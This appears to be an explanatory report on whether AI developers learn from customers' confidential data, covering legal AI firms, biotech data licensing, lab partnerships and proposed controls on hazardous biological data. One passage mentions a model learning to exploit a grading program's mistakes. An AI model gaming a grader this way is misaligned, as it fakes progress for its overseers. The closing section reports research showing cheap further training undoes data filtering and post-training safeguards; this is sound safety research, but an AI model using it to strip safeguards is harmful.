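In 2024 Harvey published results on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks with marking criteria written by experts, in which its system did substantially better than its competitors. Harvey (2025) reported that by May 2025 seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, had passed its system's original score when run inside Harvey's software. Harvey then added Anthropic's and Google's models to its product. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, an analyst's account, concludes that general reasoning models forced the company to scrap its fine-tuned legal model. Harvey has not confirmed this, but *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) describes a product that sends each task to whichever general model suits it, such as Claude Opus 4.6 for multi-step legal analysis.

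Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on BigLaw Bench rose from about 60% around the time of GPT-4o to about 90% by GPT-5. One task concerned the distinction in US evidence law between statements that are not hearsay and hearsay that is admissible anyway. Early models often mixed up the two categories or swapped them entirely, but most models now get them right. Any evidence textbook explains the distinction, so a model could learn it without seeing a client's files.

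Harvey continued to fine-tune models for narrower jobs. VentureBeat reported that reinforcement fine-tuning raised Harvey's F1 score for extracting citations by 20%, and that the resulting model matched GPT-4o's accuracy and ran faster. Pereyra later said that further training a model for broader legal skill had not been worth the effort, because the next general model soon matched the gain.

### Thomson Reuters' custom o1-mini

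In November 2024 Thomson Reuters (2024) announced that it was testing a custom version of OpenAI's o1-mini in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. The two companies had built the custom model from Thomson Reuters' proprietary datasets. The task they discussed publicly was finding privileged emails, which a party to a lawsuit may withhold from the other side because they seek or give legal advice. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, said in VentureBeat's *Thomson Reuters’ CoCounsel redefines legal AI with OpenAI’s o1-mini model* that the model caught subtle cases that GPT-4 had missed.

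Neither company published a figure for the gain. Hron attributed it to o1-mini's reasoning, which the ordinary version also had, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much the customisation added.

The companies did not announce who owned the model either. If OpenAI's usual terms applied, Thomson Reuters had exclusive use of it until OpenAI retired o1-mini.

OpenAI also learned from the project. Its head of platform sales, James Dyett, said that insights from large customers "enable us to improve our model capabilities", and Hron said that his company's testing helped developers improve their models.

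### Why clients' files stay out of training

In a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Pereyra said that Harvey cannot train even its own models on its customers' data because the material is privileged. Privilege lets clients keep communications with their lawyers out of court, and they can lose it if someone discloses those communications to outsiders. Lawyers also have a broader duty of confidentiality, which covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client. Only the client can waive these protections, so a law firm cannot trade its files for cheaper tokens without the client's consent.

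A law firm's files also contain other parties' confidential information. When a firm advises on a takeover, it receives a data room, a collection of the target company's contracts and other papers that may run to 10,000 documents. The target company shared these for that deal and would presumably object to any other use.

Even a private model for a single firm is difficult. Large firms often act for clients whose interests conflict, and separate the lawyers for each with "ethical walls". A model trained on all the firm's files could reveal one client's secrets to a lawyer for the other. In LawSites' *As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-Based Legal App Harvey Firmwide* (2023), Harvey's founders described fine-tuning a model on each firm's past work, and even on a single case. A year later Weinberg warned that training one model on all of a firm's documents would leak data. By 2026, according to Grupen,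 Harvey barred every developer it used from retaining customer data, letting employees read it or training on it.

The files would leave out much of the expertise anyway. A final purchase agreement sometimes becomes public, but the data room and the negotiations behind it do not. Lawyers also don't usually record why they rejected an argument. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) makes the same point in *How we built Thomson* about Thomson Reuters' own 1,500 or so attorney-editors, much of whose skill is in the drafts they discarded and the authorities they abandoned. He gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, which matters a great deal in most commercial contracts and very little in a non-disclosure agreement. A model that has learned only legal doctrine will flag it as equally urgent in both.

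Experts also disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal benchmark in which three specialists marked the same answers out of ten and differed by nearly two points on average. A developer that simply trains on all their marks teaches the model a blend of incompatible standards.

### Training without clients' data

Harvey and Thomson Reuters have since trained their own models on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Both say they used no customer data.

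Harvey's lawyers start by writing the marking scheme, which lists the problems that a careful review of a data room should find, such as a missing contract or two contracts that contradict each other. An AI model then generates a fictional data room containing those problems, and outside contractors help make the documents realistic. A grader can then use the list to check whether a model finds the problems.

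In the second half of 2026, Harvey trained Tenet, based on the Chinese model Kimi K3, on about 1,750 legal assignments with an average of 50 marking criteria each. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen assignments as Kimi K3, an increase of nine percentage points, so Tenet still completed only about one in five. On the hardest questions in a separate test of professional reasoning in law and finance, the training raised the score only from 36.0% to 36.8%. It seems to have improved how the model handles long assignments much more than how well it reasons about legal questions.

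On a narrower task, the gain was large enough to beat the best general models. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* describes a model trained on data from public filings, contracts and emails to answer the same set of questions about thousands of documents. It scored 0.903, compared with 0.867 for Claude Fable 5, with every model limited to minimal reasoning to keep the product fast.

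Thomson Reuters had much more material of its own. It trained its model, Thomson, on content from Westlaw and its other services, along with examples and marking criteria from its lawyers. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) puts the total cost at about $40 million, of which the final training run took $450,000. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, compared it with the model they started from, Qwen3.5, and with general models from other developers:

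| Test (scores out of 100) | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks | 78.8 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Understanding contracts | 68.4 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Harvey's benchmark of long assignments | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Average of all legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |

The further training clearly improved Qwen3.5, especially on long assignments. But Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reached the same average without Thomson Reuters' training programme.

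Westlaw's content was most valuable when a model could search it. Thomson Reuters first compared its own model, Thomson, which had access to that content, with general models that had only the open web, and Thomson's citations were far more reliable. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) pointed out that this comparison was unfair. Hron then disclosed that four models with access to the content scored between 0.81 and 0.91. Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one of the others beat it. A publisher can sell this kind of access without letting a developer train on its content.

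Blind comparisons by experts favoured Thomson more strongly. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson to Opus 4.8 in 63% of comparisons and Opus in 26%. Since Thomson Reuters' experts had also written many of the training examples, the model may have learned their taste as well as their knowledge. Thomson could still pull ahead, because the company has used less than a tenth of its content so far.

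### Anthropic enters the market

Anthropic released a legal plugin for Cowork, its AI agent for office work, in February 2026. Shares in Thomson Reuters and its rivals RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell sharply, although LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) describes that first plugin as relatively modest. In May Anthropic added 12 more plugins for fields such as employment law and litigation, and more than 20 connectors that let Claude use other companies' legal software. Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced further tools in October.

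Legal software firms mostly chose to co-operate with model developers. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both built connectors to Claude, and Thomson Reuters had already rebuilt CoCounsel on Anthropic's technology. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who leads its legal product, called the relationship "a better together story". But in Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, Weinberg said that he and Pereyra had expected for years to compete with the developers and were "prepared to compete".

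Anthropic did not need to train a model on legal files to launch these products. A plugin adds instructions, templates and connections to a general model, and users start by answering questions about their own rules and house style. But Pike said that working with legal customers informs what Anthropic builds. One customer, the law firm Freshfields, has given Claude to thousands of lawyers in 33 offices. Anthropic can learn from customers like this which tasks lawyers want done and where Claude fails.

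### Did customers teach the models?

Semafor reported in July 2026 that some executives see AI developers' practice of sending engineers to help customers as a form of reconnaissance. The developers say they will not use customers' data to compete with those customers. Semafor also named Harvey among the companies hurt most by Anthropic's products.

Pereyra said Harvey shares data with the developers to help them improve their models, because better models improve Harvey's product. He did not describe the data. It is most likely test tasks and answers written by Harvey's own lawyers, since Harvey bans training on clients' material. Some of the rise from 60% to 90% on BigLaw Bench may therefore reflect data that Harvey shared to help improve the models. The benchmark cannot separate this effect from general progress or from what developers learned from experts they hired themselves.

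No public evidence shows that a developer trained a general model on law firms' confidential work. Contracts forbid it, and a developer that really retains nothing has nothing to train on. An outsider would struggle to detect a breach, but the performance of GLM-5.2 suggests that a developer would not need to commit one. Z.ai is not known to have had access to large Western firms' work, yet its model comes within 0.2 points of Opus 4.8 on the legal average. (It may have learned partly from American models' answers, in which case this evidence is weaker.)

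This makes law a useful test case for deciding whether to monitor customers' data as a source of dangerous capability. Models reached a high standard on many expert-written legal tasks, apparently with little or no use of clients' files, in a field where mass harm is not a concern. A regulator that tracked only customers' data would have had little warning of the improvement. Customers' data might still add something. Pereyra says one of Harvey's biggest challenges is the gap between its invented cases and what lawyers actually ask its product to do, and Harvey cannot look at customers' data to close that gap.

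The result may not carry over to biology. A lawyer who writes a mistake into an invented contract knows the mistake is there, but a chemist who invents a molecule has to run an experiment to find out what it does.

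## Biology: the attempts to obtain drug companies' research data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all looked for unpublished biological data to license, but many companies that hold such data are reluctant to trust them with it. Drug companies still buy the AI developers' models. Anthropic has begun to run its own experiments and, like OpenAI, to buy small biotech companies. There is no public evidence that a drug company's unpublished results have improved a general model.

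### Why biology is harder than code

Much of the best data in drug research is private, and checking an answer usually takes laboratory work. In programming, by contrast, an enormous amount of working code is public, and a model can often check its own code by running a test. Drug companies have paid heavily for data from failed experiments, measurements of how molecules behave and analyses of patients' tissue, and a competitor could use this data to avoid the same expense. Patients who gave samples for research on their disease may not have agreed to let them be used to train a commercial AI model.

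Failed experiments matter because leaving them out makes drug candidates look more likely to work than they are. Suppose scientists test 100 candidate molecules and ten work. They publish nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Half the molecules in the literature then appear to work, and a model trained only on papers will greatly overestimate the next molecule's chance of working. These numbers are invented, but Babylon's chief executive complained about this bias. The 81 unpublished failures would correct the error, and they are in the companies' own records.

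The time it takes to check a model's answers limits how a developer can train it. A run of reinforcement fine-tuning on 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each, needs 8,000 scores. A computer can run 8,000 short software tests in an afternoon. BigHat Biosciences, which uses AI and an automated laboratory to improve candidate drugs, tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in roughly ten weeks, according to 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. At that speed, 8,000 measurements would take about a year and a half.

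A developer can instead grade the model's answers with a program that predicts the laboratory result. This is fast, but the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes, as the small Llama model did in the gene experiment. Someone still has to test a sample of the answers in a laboratory to check whether the model is really improving.

### The search for data to license

The Information's *OpenAI, Anthropic Discuss Data Deals With Biotech and Other Companies* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in talks with startups and public companies to license specialised training data, including data on genomics. In the preceding months, OpenAI staff had spoken to Revvity, which sells diagnostics to the life sciences industry, and to the accounting software firm Xero.

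The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, from around the start of December 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need data from industries such as biotech, finance and energy to develop superhuman AI in those fields, but that many companies are wary of trusting them.

A biotech company would understandably hesitate to share its data. It can end a contract, but it cannot take back what a model has learned, and its competitors can buy access to the same model, which makes a fair price hard to set. Anthropic has also been developing its own drugs since June 2026. A spokesperson said that the company is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). That may be true of the neglected diseases Anthropic has chosen so far, but a company whose main asset is its data would want that promise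 in a contract.

Drug companies can use these models without letting developers train on their data. When a scientist puts a confidential trial plan into a prompt, the model can use the plan in its answer, but its weights do not change. The model would learn from the plan only if the developer later trained it on a stored copy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts forbid such training by default.

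A company can therefore be a large customer and contribute nothing to training. Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS) agreed in May 2026 to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic’s Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption*. PharmExec's *Pharma Roundup* (2026) reports that its engineers will use Claude Code to build software and AI tools for reuse across the company. Novo Nordisk buys from both developers. According to Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026), it uses OpenAI's life-sciences model to analyse complex datasets, and in September it chose Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, as part of a plan to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company".

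*ChatGPT, Claude, or Gemini?* (2026), a newsletter's survey, counted 27 confirmed partnerships between large drug companies and Anthropic, OpenAI or Google by May 2026. It found that one large company, GSK, had decided to build everything itself. The count is a poor guide to how much data drug companies have shared, because it treats deals to use a chatbot the same as deals to train one.

Drug companies do not object to all training on their data. Moran (2025), in *Pharma pools structural data to boost power of AI in drug discovery*, describes several that agreed to let a shared model learn from their proprietary structural data, which records the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. One way to arrange this is *federated learning*:

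1. Each company receives a copy of the model and trains it on its own computers.
2. It sends back only the changes to the weights, and the data stays where it is.
3. A coordinator averages the changes from all the companies and sends out the improved model for another round.

With *n* companies, of which company *i* holds a share *sᵢ* of all the examples and proposes a change Δ*ᵢ*, the new weights are

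θ_new = θ_old + Σ sᵢ Δᵢ

The method does not protect the data completely, since an expert can sometimes reconstruct part of it from the changes. But every contributor gets a better model than it could have trained alone, and the group can decide who else may use it. A frontier developer that licenses data usually offers money instead, and may make the improved model available to everyone. To get this data, OpenAI or Anthropic may have to offer a similar bargain, such as a specialised model that only the contributors can use. That would not help a developer whose aim is to improve its general model.

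### GPT-Rosalind and its training

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the model is optimised for scientific work, understands chemistry, protein engineering and genomics more deeply, and uses scientific tools more skilfully. It names no dataset, supplier or customer whose data went into training. It says OpenAI can continue to train and evaluate its models "against real scientific tasks". These tasks could come from customers, hired experts or published papers.

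According to the announcement, OpenAI was working with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher to apply the model. Applying a model to a company's research is very different from training on that research. The first customers also needed Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI does not let enterprise customers share their traffic for training, so their work could not reach a later model by the most straightforward route.

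OpenAI later updated GPT-Rosalind to build on GPT-5.5, its general model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the two models on three of OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Predicting a drug's potency and toxicity, improving molecules, planning their synthesis | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
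| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic and other biological data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | Predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

The specialised model is better on all three, but only slightly better on the first two. MedChemBench is where private assay results ought to help most, and the gain there was 2.4 percentage points. Amazon's Nova model, by comparison, cut its average error by 37% after training on tens of thousands of measurements. The two results use different scales, but GPT-Rosalind's modest gain gives no sign that OpenAI had obtained a large collection of drug companies' measurements for it. (If GPT-5.5 had already learned from the same data, the comparison would not reveal it.)

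The largest gain was on LabWorkBench, which uses proprietary data. OpenAI does not say who owns the data. It cites the secrecy as a reason to trust the result.

### Tests on data the model has not seen

The same reasoning lay behind OpenAI's test with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies. Dyno supplied unpublished RNA sequences, and GPT-Rosalind had to predict a sequence's function in one task and generate new sequences in another. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of those scores on prediction and at about the 84th on generation.

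Taking the best of ten makes a large difference. Suppose that each submission were only as good as that of an expert chosen at random. Its percentile would then be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that the best of ten independent submissions exceeds percentile *q* is

1 − (q/100)¹⁰

For the 95th percentile, this comes to about 40%. The best of the ten would typically land around the 93rd percentile, so the 84th would be slightly disappointing. Ten answers from one model probably resemble each other more than ten experts' answers do, which would weaken the effect. OpenAI does not say whether somebody picked the best submission after seeing the scores or GPT-Rosalind picked it beforehand. The result is much more impressive if the model picked it.

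The test is still useful to a drug company, because a laboratory that can try ten designs mostly cares about the best one. But the percentiles do not show that a typical answer from GPT-Rosalind beats 95% of experts.

**Testing a model on a customer's data does not train the model on that data, because its weights stay fixed during the test.** The results can still influence development slightly. If OpenAI used Dyno's scores to choose the best of eight versions of a model, the choice would add at most three bits (log₂ 8) of information about the sequences to the released version. Training on the sequences could transfer far more, but would make them less reliable as a test for later models. OpenAI therefore has a practical reason to keep them out of training, although its announcement does not describe what Dyno's contract allows.

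GPT-Rosalind's results on public tests were mixed at launch. It had the best published score on BixBench, a test of bioinformatics and data analysis, but beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only six of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2. Its biggest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, a standard way of copying and joining pieces of DNA.

LifeSciBench can guide model development, as OpenAI intended the Pioneers Program's tests to do. OpenAI designed it to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind, using tasks that academic and industry experts consider valuable. The tasks cover six areas, including handling evidence, designing experiments and communicating results, and outside experts judge the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind leads on the benchmark.

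### Who can use it

GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to approved Enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI then opened it to eligible organisations in other countries and offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The model left preview on 11 September 2026, and OpenAI's published prices took effect on 5 October.

To use GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. These conditions exist because some biological knowledge could help someone cause an epidemic. None of them requires a customer to share data. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's general models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools, so part of GPT-Rosalind's usefulness does not depend on specialised training.

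Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly lets trusted institutions use its most powerful models with looser restrictions for legitimate biological research.

### Anthropic's six drug-development partnerships

Anthropic has worked more closely with a few drug developers. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (27 October 2026) describes "deep research partnerships" between Anthropic scientists and six organisations. Three of the projects produced new laboratory results, which 龙 summarises.

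Generate Biomedicines is working on CAR-T therapy, in which doctors give a patient's immune cells a receptor that recognises cancer. The treatment works against blood cancers, and the company wants to extend it to solid tumours. Six scientists used Claude Code to redesign a key part of the genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version. In laboratory tests, immune cells with this design made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

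Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by removing IgE, the antibody that triggers them, from immune cells. Existing treatments only neutralise the IgE circulating in the blood. Claude turned this goal into a detailed plan and produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, with little human help. Early screening found three that bound IgE and 20 that removed it from immune cells, and three of those 20 outperformed the standard drug.

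BigHat used Claude during its ten weeks of testing. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalysed the raw data, then changed the measure of success and the plan for the remaining experiments. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly. A candidate aimed at cancer cells stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped more than 100 times more slowly.

The other three projects concerned documents and decisions:

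- **Enveda** connected its manufacturing files to Claude. In 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed. The time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours that would normally take people about three months.
- **The Column Group**, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades to run more drug programmes with fewer staff. Its first tool for Claude assesses whether a biological target is worth pursuing, and the company has applied it to 45 pairs of targets and diseases.
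- **BMS**, the most recent partner, uses Claude to review plans for early clinical trials and estimate their chances of success. A senior vice president there, Michael Pourdehnad, said that one prompt produced a preliminary analysis that would normally have taken days. The two companies plan to expand the work in 2027.

These results are promising, but Anthropic had good reason to choose impressive ones. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced them a day after filing to list its shares on Nasdaq, and that the filing put the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits. Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the scientists. For example, BigHat was using AI to improve molecules before this project, and a team without Claude might also have made some of the gains. Most of the work is still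 far from trials in people.

Anthropic says that it "learned a lot" from the six projects together about how Claude can support drug development and how the company will need to improve it. Each project could have taught it something different. Enveda's review gives a list of real mistakes in manufacturing files, which would make a good test. BigHat's change of plan is an example of scientific judgement, since the team had to recognise that it was measuring the wrong thing. The Divergence project may be the most valuable for training because it pairs a large set of Claude's own designs with evidence of which ones worked. Anthropic could not get a similar record of its model's failures from published papers.

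龙 does not discuss whether Anthropic may train on any of this. Anthropic's usual commercial terms would require the partner's agreement, but a research partnership may have its own contract. BMS says it uses Claude to analyse proprietary data, which Claude can do without being trained on it.

### Experiments without customers

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would start its own programmes to find treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company expects this firsthand experience to help it build better models and tools. Unlike the partnerships, Anthropic's own experiments should produce results it can train on without a customer's permission.

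Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had extended its biology work beyond computers by opening a wet laboratory, used for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Robots controlled by Claude will do some of the work, and outside partners will do some of the rest. Anthropic said the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically".

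Claude can control laboratory equipment through the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that Anthropic developed with the medical research institute HHMI. It can operate several instruments in the right order, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and correct the error. A laboratory run this way could record every instruction alongside every result, including the failures. Its records would be better organised than most data a developer could buy from a drug company, whose scientists kept notes for other purposes. However, one new laboratory cannot soon match the decades of measurements that a large drug company holds, and it has no patients from whom to collect data.

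Anthropic has already shown that Claude can do some useful biology without a customer's data. Its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test in which Claude designed *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein involved in a disease. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its individual designs bound. A specialist would traditionally have needed weeks or months for each target.

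A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, produced 12 designs, six of which worked. Deutscher gives the usual success rate as 10–15%. If the true rate were 15%, six or more of 12 designs would work by chance about once in 200 attempts. But some targets are much easier than others, so the comparison depends on which ones Anthropic chose.

Claude did this by running open-source models that other scientists had built and released for designing proteins and predicting their structures. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Claude's skill was in choosing and combining these tools, which held most of the knowledge of protein structure.

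An internal Anthropic model then rewrote more than 30 such tools in just under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average. As computing gets cheaper, laboratory tests make up a larger share of the cost. Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio, which tests proteins for other companies, are sponsoring a design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 entries. That is about five times as many as BigHat tested in its project with Claude. If the sponsors obtain the right to train on the results, they will have a large set of successes and failures that no drug company had to release.

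Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a previously unknown enzyme system with similarities to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some scientists considered the claims overblown, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026).

### Buying biotech companies

A developer that cannot license a company's knowledge can sometimes buy the company. In April 2026, Anthropic acquired Coefficient Bio, a startup that had been working in secret, for a reported $400 million in stock. The price is high for a young company, but Coefficient had disclosed so little that outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for data and how much was for staff or software.

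In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose one employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He was working on two rare muscular dystrophies that affect children. With Claude's help he managed contracts and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and in less than 18 months he took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. Tranbarger now continues the work at Anthropic, which hopes to be ready for human trials by the end of 2028 at the earliest. A one-person company cannot have had many unpublished measurements, but Anthropic gained a drug programme and someone who had learned to run one almost entirely through Claude.

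OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio in October also mainly concerned how companies develop drugs. Orchestra makes AI agents that monitor studies, track schedules and warn of delays. OpenAI did not disclose the price. Mills reports that OpenAI will add Orchestra's team and technology to its Rosalind products. The software could help OpenAI's models organise a drug programme, but information about schedules would not help them predict whether a molecule is toxic.

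None of these three companies is known to have owned a large archive of experimental results, but a big drug company would have one. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier developer to buy a big drug company outright in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. The buyer would get decades of trial records and data on failed compounds, along with the scientists who can interpret them. It would still have to respect patients' consent and the company's contracts with its research partners, so it might not be free to train on all of the data.

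## Controls on hazardous biological training data

Most of the data that AI developers want from drug companies would not help anyone create a dangerous pathogen. In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed restricting the small part of biological data that might. Their premise that this would limit dangerous capabilities is fairly well supported for models trained on DNA and protein sequences. It is less well supported for general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now score far above experts on virology questions without any known use of customers' data.

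### The five data levels

The idea of controlling hazardous biological data grew out of a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as bioweapons development. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, then set out a plan. Euronews (2026) described the plan as an open letter from more than 100 researchers, but it has 12 authors, and the larger group endorsed only the general idea.

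In a companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Genetic sequences, protein structures | Managed, with logs and download limits |
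| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist and escape detection | Measurements of which hosts a virus can infect | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Sequences labelled with laboratory results, animal studies | Approved uses in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | The same kinds of measurements on such variants | Pre-screened users in a secure environment |

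BDL-1 consists of raw sequences and structures. The higher levels are mostly *functional data*, laboratory measurements of what a virus with a particular sequence does. The proposers consider functional data more hazardous because so much happens inside a cell or an animal that a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its sequence alone.

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would run their code there instead of downloading the data, and the operator would check every result before it left. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to analyse patients' records. If someone trained a model on highly hazardous data inside the environment, the operator should not let the raw weights out.

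Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist leading an experiment would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

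The rules would apply to private companies as well as universities and public databases, but only to newly created data, so a vaccine company's existing archive would be exempt. If Congress does not act quickly, the proposers want agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to start with their own rules. The NIH's biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that accept its grants, so an NIH version would probably not cover many of the companies whose data AI developers want to license.

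A strict ban on exporting weights would also make a licence less valuable. A company could let OpenAI train a model on BDL-4 measurements inside the secure environment, but OpenAI could not then use that model in ChatGPT.

### Does the data create the capability?

The most direct evidence comes from models that learn from DNA or protein sequences much as ChatGPT learns from text. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model was then poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein model, noticeably lowered its scores on virus-related tests. Some of the proposers later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, which improved its performance on virus-related tasks.

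In a larger experiment in October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied versions of the protein model ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at several tasks on viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The loss was concentrated in viruses that infect humans and grew with model size. But anyone who had the missing sequences could cheaply restore the lost performance, even in the largest model.

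This is a problem for developers who rely on filtering to make a model safe to release. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The proposers, two of whom worked on the ESM-2 study, see the same result as an argument for controlling the data itself. If computing is cheap and only the data is missing, it makes sense to restrict access to the data.

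However, these experiments removed sequences and proteins, which belong in BDL-1, and did not test functional data, for which Bloomfield and colleagues want the strictest controls. They acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say their levels would need revision if models turn out to generalise well from large amounts of sequence data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how removing text about hazardous biology from training data affects language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, a filter first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training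 and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

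That is still a small amount of text, about 0.06% of what the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, and note that the harmless documents and questions for their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were much smaller than frontier models, and could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. None of the defences the researchers tried, alone or together, withstood every attack.

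The researchers see a possible use for this weakness. A developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user needs it.

Reducing the amount of biology in the training data without removing a subject entirely may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it used only about half as much of several biology datasets as usual. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had not had its biology data cut. The two performed about equally well on biology. They were different models, so the comparison is rough, but simple arithmetic makes the result unsurprising. Suppose ten documents state the same fact and a developer discards each with a probability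 of one half. The chance of losing all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A fact that appears in only one document, as an unpublished measurement might, would disappear half the time.

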